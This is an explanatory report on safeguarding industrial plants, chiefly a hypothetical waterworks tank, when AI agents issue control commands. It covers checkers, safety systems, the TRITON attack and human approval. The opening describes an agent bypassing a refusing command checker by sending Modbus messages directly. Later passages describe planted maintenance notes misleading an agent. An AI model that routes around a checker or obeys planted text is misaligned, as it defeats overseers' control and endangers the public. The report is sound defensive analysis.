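A checker protects the controller only from commands that pass through it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* includes a proof that no output from a language model can cause a forbidden action, however persuasive the text that misled the model. The proof assumes that the checker's program is correct and that every action goes through it. The second assumption is harder to meet with a Modbus controller, because the controller also accepts commands from the agent's other tools. An agent that can run programs on a computer in the plant's network could send a Modbus message itself. It might do so only because the checker had refused its request and it was looking for another way to finish the task.

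The waterworks can keep the agent from bypassing the checker by removing the other routes to the controller. It can run the checker on a separate computer, under an account that the agent can't use, and set the firewall so that only this computer can reach the controller. The Duke laboratory did much of this by confining the agent to a channel that leads only to the checker. The researchers still found a path that bypassed the approval step. They had left it open because closing it would have slowed the agent down, and they plan to close it later. An owner under pressure to keep a plant running might well leave a similar path open.

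The checker can stop a misled or mistaken agent from setting the tank to 95 percent. It does not protect the controller from anyone else on the network, because commands sent directly to the controller bypass the checker.

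## The case for a plant that stays safe whatever command arrives

A flood at the waterworks requires both a bad command and a tank that can overflow. Authentication, firewalls and command checkers address only the first condition. Safety engineers address the second by assuming the control system will eventually issue the worst command it can, and using separate equipment to keep that command from causing harm. The source of the command then matters much less, because an overflow pipe carries off the surplus water whether an outsider wrote to the controller, a planted note misled the agent, or the agent mistook centimetres for percent.

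Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora generator test, applies this thinking to cyber attacks under the name Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE). *Cyber Informed Engineering (CIE) Principles Slide Presentation* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) describes it as using design decisions and engineering controls to remove or reduce the openings for an attack. Under the first principle in the laboratory's *CIE Principle Notes Workbook* (2025), engineers ask which functions a system must maintain and which consequences it must prevent before they choose controls. According to *Transforming Critical Infrastructure Security With Cyber-Informed Engineering*, a white paper from the consultancy 1898 & Co., a related method from the laboratory starts by assuming that a capable attacker can get past the perimeter.

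At the waterworks, the engineers might list a flooded pump room, a chlorine overdose and an empty tank during a fire among the outcomes to prevent. To prevent the overdose, they could fit a dosing pump that delivers a safe dose even at full speed, so that no number anyone writes to a register could poison the town. But the operators also couldn't raise the dose much if a burst main let dirty water into the pipes.

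Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* is meant to complement existing security standards, not replace them. The guide reports no trials, so the better evidence for its approach comes from incidents such as one at a Norwegian dam, where hackers released water but the river below had room for all of it.

### Springs, floats and safety controllers

The simplest protections have no program. In a relief valve, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. A bursting disc is a thin membrane that tears at a set pressure. Neither has a network connection, so no message can change the pressure at which it opens. Both can still fail, for instance if dirt blocks them.

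An interlock prevents an action unless some condition holds. For example, a microwave oven won't start with its door open. A hardwired interlock does this with switches and relays instead of software. The waterworks could mount a float switch in the tank at 3.85 m and wire it to a second shut-off valve on the inlet pipe. When the water lifts the float, the switch cuts the valve's power and a spring closes it, regardless of the controller's commands. If the valve takes 20 seconds to close and water enters at 0.05 m³ per second, the level rises another 0.1 m and stops at 3.95 m, just below the 4.0 m limit.

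Some hazards depend on several temperatures, pressures and flows at once, so a float cannot detect them. For these, plants use a safety system (formally, a safety instrumented system). It has its own sensors, a specialised controller called a logic solver, and its own valves or breakers. Its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. A safety function is the chain from sensor to valve that guards against one particular hazard. However, the logic solver is a computer that somebody has to be able to program.

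### Six overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is the standard example of what can go wrong when software replaces hardware interlocks. Its predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, grew out of machines that could work without a computer. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, write that the computer in these two models merely added convenience and that the standard hardware interlocks stayed in place. Leveson recounts in *Safeware* that the manufacturer trusted the computer more for the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections.

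The Therac-25 massively overdosed six people. A bug related to one of the accidents also turned up in the Therac-20's software, but that machine still had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to protect the patient.

Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that designers were still replacing hardware backups with software, or using software to control the backups they kept. An owner with a good command checker could easily make the same mistake and decide that the float switch is no longer worth testing.

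### What IEC 61511 requires

The main standard for safety systems in process plants is IEC 61511. Its first edition, IEC (2003), requires the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system, unless the control system is also built to the safety standard, which is expensive. This independence extends to programming, so nobody with access to the ordinary control software should be able to use it to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. An agent that may rewrite the tank's control program should therefore have no way to disable the float switch.

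The standard also restricts sharing parts between control and protection. If the failure of one device would both upset the process and disable the protection, designers may share it only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The command checker approved a command that would cause a flood because the level sensor was stuck at 3.2 m. A safety function that used the same sensor would have failed at the same moment.

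Two further rules matter if an agent is giving the commands. Once the safety system has brought the process to a safe state, it must normally hold the process there until a reset. The system must also normally have a manual trigger, such as a stop button, that works without the logic solver.

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that has to act at most once a year, the level depends on the probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often, engineers can use the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

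| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

SIL 4 is rare in the process industry. If an analysis calls for it, the standard tells designers to consider changing the process itself or adding other layers of protection. CIE gives much the same advice.

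Under these rules, designers may not assume that ordinary control equipment fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. If they count it as a layer of protection, they may claim only that it reduces the risk by a factor of less than 10. The same cap would presumably apply to a command checker that runs as ordinary control software, however good its rules are.

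### A demand every month

In safety engineering, a demand is an event that requires a safety function to act. For the float switch, the demand is water reaching 3.85 m. How often the tank floods depends on how often the water reaches that level and how often the switch and its valve fail to respond.

Suppose the float switch or its valve fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, or 0.01 times a year. Nobody notices such a failure until the next test or demand. If staff test the function once a year, that takes about six months on average, so the probability that the function is out of action at any given moment is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is within the band for SIL 2.

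With an ordinary control system, the designers expect one demand in ten years, or 0.1 a year. The expected number of floods is then:

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one in 2,000 years

The waterworks then lets an agent set the target. The agent handles one request a day and gets one in 30 so wrong that the water reaches the float. That makes about 12 demands a year, and the same multiplication gives 0.06 floods a year. This figure is too high, because the tank floods only if the safety function has failed, which happens only 0.01 times a year. King warns safety engineers about this mistake in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, and the British regulator, HSE, considers the simple equations suitable only for functions with at most one demand a year.

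For a simple function without backup parts, King gives a formula that works at both low and high demand rates:

H = λ · (1 − e^(−DT/2))

*H* is the number of harmful events a year, λ is the safety function's dangerous failure rate, *D* is the number of demands a year, and *T* is the time between tests in years.

| Demands a year | Floods a year by simple multiplication | Floods a year by King's formula | Average time between floods |
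|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 250 years |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 365 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 100 years |

The annual test nearly always finds a failure before the safety function is needed if demands come once in ten years. But if a demand comes every month, it usually arrives before the test, so almost every failure leads to a flood. The flood rate then approaches the safety function's failure rate, which is 20 times the flood rate the designers promised.

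The safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe enough, no longer holds because it assumed 0.1 demands a year, not one a month. Nobody has changed the safety system, and it looks more reliable than before because it works every month. The rate of one demand a month is illustrative, and a good agent might cause far fewer. Owners can check by counting how often the safety function acts and comparing that with the demand rate they assumed, which IEC 61511 requires them to record.

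Improving the agent so that it caused a demand every two months instead of every month would cut the flood rate by only 5 percent. A command checker that stopped nine in ten of the monthly demands would cut the rate to 0.0045 a year, still nine times the original figure.

More frequent testing isn't practical either. In King's formula, the result depends on *D* multiplied by *T*, so 120 times as many demands would need 120 times as many tests, or one every three days. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) calculate in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* that a gas flare with 20 demands a year and a strict safety target would need 359 tests a year. They consider this unrealistic and likely to wear out the equipment, and suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests. That would reduce the work of testing at the waterworks, but any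 failed response to a real demand there would cause a flood.

A protection that still works after the safety function has failed does help. An overflow pipe that works 99 times in 100 would cut the flood rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 a year, however often the agent makes mistakes. In King's case, an oil and gas project, operators expected about 22 demands a year on a function that guards a gas vessel against overpressure. A bursting disc and a second mechanical relief device backed up that function, so SIL 1 was enough to reach a target of one accident in a million years.

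The change in demand rate can also affect the hardware an owner has to buy. A failure rate of 0.01 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so by the hourly measure the float switch and its valve reach only SIL 1. Lundteigen and colleagues add that a SIL 2 function with more than one demand a year must tolerate a hardware fault, which in practice means duplicate parts. For such functions, IEC 61511 permits either measure and gives no guidance on which to use, though the choice can change the level an owner has to meet.

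Even without agents, some safety functions have more than one demand a year. King collected figures from five sets of safety functions in the process industries, in which between 1 and 10 percent did. Agents could increase the number of such functions in plants whose owners still assume that demands are rare.

These figures cover only random part failures. They don't cover an attacker who disables the safety function and then creates the dangerous condition it is meant to handle. The Therac-25 also had a probabilistic risk assessment, which Leveson, quoted by Create Digital, says led to "dangerous complacency".

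### The refinery that shut itself down

In 2017, intruders installed malware on the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, were designed to shut the plant down in an emergency. Researchers later named the malware TRITON, and it was the first known to target a safety system directly.

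The intruders were in the company's office network by May, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022). On 2 June, they accidentally shut down one safety controller, and the refinery stopped for a week. Schneider's specialists took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, E&E News reported in 2019. The plant blamed the shutdown on a mechanical fault and restarted, which gave the intruders two more months.

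On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers shut the refinery down again. Engineers in the control room had noticed nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the stoppage lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue. Nobody reported physical damage in either shutdown.

A fault in the malware caused the second shutdown. Each controller had redundant processors that compared their program code. The altered code failed that check, so the controllers put the plant in a safe state, as designed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in TRITON.

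Investigators concluded that the intruders had wanted something else. A US indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that they designed the malware to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. Anyone who then pushed the process past its limits could have caused an explosion or released toxic hydrogen sulfide. The indictment charges an employee of a research institute tied to Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the US government holds the institute responsible.

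Several separations between systems had failed before the intruders got that far. A poorly configured firewall let them into the office network, and from there they could cross into the plant's networks. *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (Chemical Processing, 2018), by two industry analysts, says the control system was connected in some way to the safety system. The computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers was also connected to those controllers while the plant was running.

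Each controller also had a physical, key-operated mode switch, but staff had left controllers in the "program" position during normal operation. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only controllers in that position, so turning a few keys to another position would probably have prevented the attack.

Schneider fixed the flaw in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use. The FBI advises owners to put safety systems on isolated networks, connect the programming computer to nothing else, and send data out through a one-way gateway. It also recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the "program" position.

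Attackers still target safety systems. According to the indictment, the same group tried and failed to break into a US refinery company's computers in 2018. The August 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA lists safety models among the Siemens controllers that attackers are seeking out.

The refinery's safety system shut the plant down, but only because the intruders had made a mistake. With better malware, they could have disabled its protection without anyone noticing. The case is therefore weak evidence that programmable safety systems can withstand a skilled attacker. It gives much stronger support for using key switches and keeping some protection that has no program to alter.

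### Control and safety in one product

Manufacturers now sell products that combine control and safety, which saves money and gives operators one set of screens and tools. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, distinguishes four designs.

| Design | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing; the controllers, networks and programming computers are separate and often come from different suppliers |
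| Interfaced | A simple data link between the controllers, typically serial or Modbus |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the programming computer, but not the controllers |
| Common | The controller itself |

When the guide appeared, integrated designs were spreading and common ones were still rare.

People who favour separating the control and safety systems argue that a single fault can then disable only one of them. Separation also makes routine work easier, because staff change the control system far more often than the safety system, and any change to a combined system could affect safety. *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security* blames marketing for the popularity of combined products and argues that sharing resources can create safety hazards and security weaknesses. According to ARC Advisory Group's *Functional Safety*, operators find it hard to identify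 the shared parts of an integrated system without outside help. They have to rely on someone else, presumably often the vendor, to show that the system complies with the standard.

Supporters of integration reply that separate systems seldom stay separate, because operators want the safety system's readings on their screens and somebody builds a link to provide them. Control Engineering's *Integrated control system can reduce cybersecurity risk* argues that a complex set of these custom links is harder to secure than one product designed as a whole. The 61508 Association says that buying from two suppliers gives some assurance that the systems won't share a fault, but nobody has necessarily checked. The maker of an integrated product, by contrast, has to address the problem explicitly, usually by building in different hardware or software, and an outside body certifies the result.

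*Sustainable cybersecurity architecture for safety instrumented systems*, a Control Engineering article published by Emerson, which sells safety systems, argues that separate, interfaced and integrated designs can all be secure if owners decide on the protections in advance and enforce them. That is probably true, but it assumes discipline that Petro Rabigh lacked.

IEC 61511 doesn't settle the dispute. It allows control and safety systems to share a network, as Chemical Processing pointed out after the TRITON attack. Its first edition even allows them to share a controller, but then any hardware or software that could harm a safety function must also meet the safety requirements. The second edition, IEC (2016), appeared the year before the attack. The 61508 Association believes cyber risk rises with integration and suggests separate programming computers for owners who want them.

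The Petro Rabigh attack does not fully support either side's argument. The plant's safety controllers were separate devices, but that was not enough to keep intruders out. The intruders needed a network path to the safety system, a computer that could program it, and a key in the wrong position. An owner worried about such an attack should probably care less about whether the safety controllers are separate devices than about who can reprogram the safety functions, and from where.

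If an engineer uses an AI tool on a computer that can program both the control system and the safety system, a misled agent may be able to change both in one session. Programming the safety system from a separate computer with no agent on it would prevent that. Operators could still see the safety system's readings through a one-way gateway, which removes much of the need for a closer connection between the two systems.

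### Harms that trip nothing

Safety functions, like a command checker's rules, cover only the hazards that somebody listed. IEC 61511 requires owners to describe each hazardous event, including those caused by several individually safe conditions occurring together, such as too many relief valves discharging into one flare. Analysts also leave some hazards out deliberately, because in many countries owners may stop adding protections once the cost is out of proportion to the reduction in risk, and a hazard that would only ruin a batch of product rarely justifies a safety system.

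An agent can therefore do a lot of damage without causing a demand. If it lowers the tank's target to 5 percent, the float switch stays still while the town loses water pressure. A second switch near the bottom could stop the outlet pumps before they run dry, but that would cut off the customers. If the agent keeps the chlorine slightly too low, the water may become unsafe to drink without any equipment reaching a limit. The agent could also slowly wear out the inlet valve. The August 2026 advisory lists lost production, poor product quality, damaged equipment and safety incidents among the possible effects of an attack.

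A plant can lose production even when its safety system works. Petro Rabigh lost 17 days of operation in 2017 even though its safety controllers brought it to a safe state both times. An attacker who only wants to stop a plant can push the process towards a limit until the safety system shuts it down, and an agent that keeps making mistakes could do the same by accident. Operators tired of the shutdowns may be tempted to bypass the safety function that causes them. The approach also requires a safe state, which a car on a motorway or a walking robot may not have.

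## The case for keeping language models out of active control

The waterworks could also decide not to let any agent send commands. The language model would only give advice, as it does behind a one-way gateway, and a person or a conventional program would make every change. Engineers who favour this arrangement still want firewalls and float switches, but they see no reason to add another source of bad commands for those protections to catch.

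Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, make this case most fully in their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in each decision.

The warning about safety decisions is close to a ban, but it is narrow, because the agencies use "safety" only for physical safety. The advice on active control is broader but weaker, since the agencies ask owners only to "limit" it. It isn't obvious which advice applies to the tank. The agent would use the same tool to lower the target from 70 to 60 percent, which looks like routine operation, and to lower it to 5 percent, which could leave the town without water to fight a fire.

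### Why the agencies are wary

The agencies worry mainly about reliability. A language model can invent a plausible reading or a plausible reason for an action, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An engineer who has seen the agent handle a full tank correctly once can't be sure it will do so again.

AI systems can also become less accurate as a plant changes, which the agencies call drift. If the town adds a housing estate, evening demand at the waterworks may no longer match the data used to build its demand forecast, and the forecast gets worse without any fault in the software.

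In some plants, an AI system may respond too slowly to meet the strict deadlines of industrial control, especially if it runs in a remote data centre. This delay hardly matters for a tank whose target changes once a day.

Also, nobody can easily trace how a language model reached a decision. After a flood, staff will therefore take longer to work out whether to repair a sensor, rewrite an instruction or stop using the model. Researchers are developing tools to explain AI decisions, but the agencies consider it an open question whether such tools will be good enough for OT.

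Finally, people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand, or miss a warning sign because the AI missed it.

The guidance is a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models should invent fewer readings, but that doesn't make their decisions easy to trace. It also worsens operators' loss of skill, because an operator whose agent errs every two years instead of every week probably won't stay in practice.

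The agencies also tell owners to consider, before choosing AI, whether an established technology would do the job. A conventional scheduling program would be enough for the tank. It could lower the level before an inspection, and engineers have used such programs for decades.

### Which AI goes where

The agencies give examples of established and possible uses of AI at each level of the Purdue model, so they do not object to all AI near machinery.

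| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses in the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | None directly; the devices supply data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Operators' screens and supervisory software for one process | Predictive models that warn of early signs of equipment trouble |
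| 3 | Site-wide systems such as the historian | Predictions of maintenance needs, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of combined plant and office data |

The agencies don't explain why language models stay so far above the controllers, but a likely reason is that these models accept any text, so engineers can't test them across their whole range of inputs. Engineers can do that with a small predictive model, which takes a fixed set of readings and returns a number or a category.

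Owners may not get to choose whether AI runs at level 1, because some new OT devices come with it built in. Some of these AI features need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell owners to demand details of the features from vendors, ask whether they can run without the vendor's cloud, and keep the ability to turn them off.

### The case for closing the loop

In closed-loop control, the AI's decisions go to the equipment without a person in between. Owners want this mainly to save energy and labour, and there is good evidence that it can.

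The best-known example is Google's data centres, where from 2016 a machine-learning system built with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind recommended cooling settings and operators applied them. The operators found this too much work, and in 2018 Google announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent the settings it chose to the local control system, which checked them against its own limits. Operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of around 30 percent, up from 12 percent when the system started.

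In 2022, an AI system from the automation company Yokogawa controlled valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days in a row. Operators had previously adjusted those valves by hand because conventional automatic control didn't work on them.

Both results come from the companies involved. Neither system was a language model, and each controlled a few quantities in one process. The results are good evidence for AI in active control but provide little evidence about language models, and they fit the agencies' division between narrow and general models. Google's experience is, however, evidence against requiring a person to approve every change, because that step had made the earlier version impractical.

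The argument for language models in particular is that they can handle faults nobody listed in advance, as the agents in the simulated block factory were meant to do. Some owners also have too few experienced staff. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 68 percent of respondents to a 2026 SANS survey said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. An agent given every manual might help a junior operator working alone on a night shift, but it could do so by giving advice and would need control only if nobody were there.

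In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that early adopters are putting AI into the control loop and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, and he gives no figures for how many sites do this. He says pressure from boards, executives and investors leads to shorter testing and less scrutiny of new vendors. He doesn't oppose AI in control, but he wants owners to test it as rigorously as they have always tested control systems and to collect enough plant data to find the cause when something goes wrong.

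### Rebooting a tank under attack

Speed is a stronger argument for giving language models active control in defence than in routine operation, because an attacker won't wait for people to confer. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, made AI-enabled defence of OT one of three areas for action. The report drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants.

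Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, tested such a defence on a software replica of a plant that they built at KTH, a university in Stockholm. The replica has three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks, which communicate over Modbus. The defending AI agent is not a language model. It learned by trial and error in a simulation. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of network traffic, from which it must guess how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its address and credentials, which removes the intruder but can also interrupt operations.

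The researchers gave each outcome a cost. A tampered tank costs 10 for every period it stays that way, and resetting a tank costs 3. If *p* is the probability that an intruder has tampered with the tank, a defender who looks only one period ahead should reset it when:

10 · p > 3

That is any probability above 30 percent. Just above this threshold, about seven in ten resets would interrupt a healthy process. In simulation, the best learned agent beat a simple rule of this kind, which was one of the comparisons.

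Whether three useful interruptions justify seven needless ones depends on the figure of 3, which the researchers chose. Restarting the control of a half-full water tank at night may do almost no harm, but restarting a boiler's control could be dangerous, and the danger would change from hour to hour. Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work doesn't yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints when they test the method on industrial equipment.

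Against three attack strategies on the replica, the best agent did nearly as well as one that could see everything the intruder did. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves, and the owner of a real plant does not have such a model for the next intruder. The researchers also did not study whether the method carries over to other networks or attacks.

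Pogorelec also notes that a plant could instead show operators the estimated probability that an intruder controls each machine. A person would then decide whether to reboot. That takes longer than 30 seconds, but the attackers at the smaller Polish heat plant explored for days before they stopped anything, and those at the Saudi refinery were in the company's network for months. In the SANS survey, defenders caught only 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours. In most of the others, defenders would have needed faster detection before a faster reboot could help, and a system that only detects intruders needs no control over the equipment.

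### Whether the operator can really check

Keeping a person in the loop protects the plant only if that person notices bad requests. Psychologists have studied people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over other evidence in front of them. This tendency, called automation bias, makes bad requests easier to miss.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention, but it missed a few events. Students without the aid responded to 97 percent of those events, compared with 59 percent for students with it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

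In the flood calculation for the float switch, an agent made 12 dangerous requests a year and the tank flooded about once in 100 years. If an operator stopped nine in ten of those requests, the tank would flood about once in 220 years. If the operator instead followed bad advice 65 percent of the time, as the students did, about eight dangerous requests a year would get through, and the tank would still flood about once in 100 years. Trained operators who know their plant should do better than students in a laboratory, but approval would have to work very well to make floods much rarer.

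Requests from an agent also compete with alarms for operators' attention. ISA-18.2, a widely used standard for alarms in process plants, treats an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely acceptable, and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. An operator who already gets six alarms an hour would reach the limit if an agent added six requests an hour.

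The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, is the usual example of an alarm flood. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds, and had no realistic chance of finding the ones that mattered.

AI can add to operators' workload with false alarms, which the agencies list among its risks. They advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If an AI system checks a pump once a minute and wrongly reports a fault 1 percent of the time, it raises about 14 false alarms a day. If the pump has one real fault a month, operators get about 430 false alarms for each real fault.

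People learn to dismiss messages that are usually harmless. Operators of the Therac-25 could continue after many of its malfunction messages by pressing a single key. According to Leveson and Turner, one therapist reported about 40 messages on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents said she had become insensitive to them.

Users of AI agents seem to behave similarly. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't measure how many harmful ones people let through. But it does mean that approving is the habit, and a plant operator who has approved 200 sensible targets in a row will probably look less closely at the next one.

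### What makes an approval worth having

The obvious remedy is to ask the operator for approval less often. One request a day to change the tank's target leaves the operator time to think. If an agent needs to make a hundred changes a day, a command checker can handle the routine ones and leave only the unusual ones to a person. If the owner can't reduce the number of requests, human approval won't protect this process.

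The operator also needs information that didn't come through the agent. An operator who looks at the same stuck sensor as the agent will agree with the agent. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. An operator at the waterworks could read the gauge on the tank itself.

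The approval screen should show the command that will go to the controller, and a conventional program should generate that display. A misled agent could describe its request as a small adjustment for the inspection while the tool call contains a value of 95 percent. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, the operator could approve that value without seeing it.

The agencies also urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend making the system wait for a person when triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the state of the plant. At the waterworks, the agent could ask in the morning for a change that takes effect in the afternoon.

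If nobody answers the request, it should lapse and the target should stay at 70 percent. The operator can then refuse by doing nothing but must act to approve, perhaps by typing the new target instead of clicking a button. This works for the tank because leaving the target alone is nearly always safe. It would not work for an overheating pump, which an independent safety function should stop without waiting for approval.

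These conditions make the agent less useful, because an operator who checks the gauge, reads the command and types the number carries out most of the steps needed to change the target. That is acceptable where the agent is useful for working out when and by how much to change the target, but a poor trade-off where it is useful for its speed, as Google found with its cooling recommendations.

Owners can also test whether approval works at their own plant, just as they test a float switch by raising the float. They could occasionally insert a bad request, with a program in place to block it if the operator approved it. If operators approved every such request, the owner would find out before a real one arrived.

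### Running without the agent

If an agent fails or staff stop trusting it, the plant has to work without it. CISA and its partners want every process with AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They tell owners to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant switches back, and to update their incident plans with steps for bypassing or replacing the AI.

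CISA returned to the subject in October 2026, when it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with NIST and NSA. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for what most people call AI. They wrote the ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but note that the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents. Their examples of an incident include agents "manipulating physical actuators in unauthorized ways".

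The agencies count an agent's action as a control incident only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. At the waterworks, a flood caused by the agent's own mistake might qualify if the agent exceeded the owner's limits, but one caused by planted text would not, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. The waterworks would need a plan for both, since staff probably couldn't tell them apart in the first hour.

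NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their task requires, building ways to block or terminate them quickly, and running drills. They also tell organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. The waterworks should also record near misses, such as a request for 95 percent that the operator refused.

Terminating an agent doesn't undo what it has done. If staff stop it just after it has set a tank's target level to 95 percent, the tank keeps filling. The stop procedure therefore also has to restore a known good target, using a program or person that doesn't depend on the agent.

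Reverting to conventional automation is fairly easy if the agent only changed setpoints, because the controller was already handling the fast control. Running by hand is much harder. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Zorz reports that only 15 percent said yes. Another 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent didn't know.

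Security chiefs, who answered a separate survey, were far more confident than practitioners. All of them expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the whole office network. 62 percent would rely on manual controls for a time, and 38 percent on isolated control systems that could run indefinitely. The two groups answered different questions, and the sample of security chiefs was smaller. Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven vendors sponsored the practitioner survey, and that several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. But vendors gain little from the most worrying of these figures, that 40 percent of practitioners don't know whether they could run their plant by hand.

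The survey covered the loss of central control systems, not AI, so it doesn't show that 85 percent of plants would stop if an agent failed. Manual operation becomes necessary when an attack disables the conventional automation too, as happened at some American water utilities in July 2026. An owner who relies on an agent for years may lose the ability to run the plant by hand and not notice.

A plant can also lose its agent for commercial reasons. Lee expects a correction in the AI market at some point and asks what happens to a plant if its AI vendor stops operating overnight. Plants already depend heavily on vendors, even without AI. In the SANS survey, 58 percent of respondents said they would be down within a year if their main automation vendor vanished, and only 10 percent said they could operate indefinitely.

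The only real way to test a fallback is to practice it, but the people who would have to run the plant by hand are often absent from exercises. The security leaders said that 83 percent of their discussion-based exercises require the office IT security team to attend, but only 58 percent require plant managers and frontline operators. The waterworks could do better at little cost by switching the agent off one day each month and having the operators run the tank without it, including an hour or two operating the valve by hand.

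## Can an authorised agent be misled, or do harm by itself?

If the waterworks gives its agent a certificate and buys a controller that checks it, every command from the agent will come with proof of who sent it. That proof is less useful if the agent sends commands the waterworks doesn't want. Programmers met this problem in the 1970s, when a program with proper permissions used them for the wrong person.

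### The compiler that erased the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. A compiler translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, and users of this one could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare, so staff gave it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. The billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for his debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

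An identity check would not have helped, because the program really was the compiler. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. He calls such a program a confused deputy. The code was correct until somebody else added a permission. Making the compiler refuse the billing file by name would have been a poor fix, since the directory held other sensitive files and staff would keep adding more.

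Hardy's remedy is a capability, an item that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't hand one over.

The waterworks could do something similar. When the operator asks for 60 percent, the program that takes his request could issue a permission to set this tank to 60 percent, once, today. If the agent then read a maintenance note containing a planted request to start a pump, the request would fail because the note carries no permission. But if the operator asks the agent to choose a suitable level, the permission has to cover a range, and the note can influence which value the agent picks. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates this problem to information-flow integrity, which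 concerns whether untrusted input can affect a trusted result. A language model receives the operator's request and the note as one stream of text, so it can rarely rule out such influence.

### A pump, a boiler and some windows

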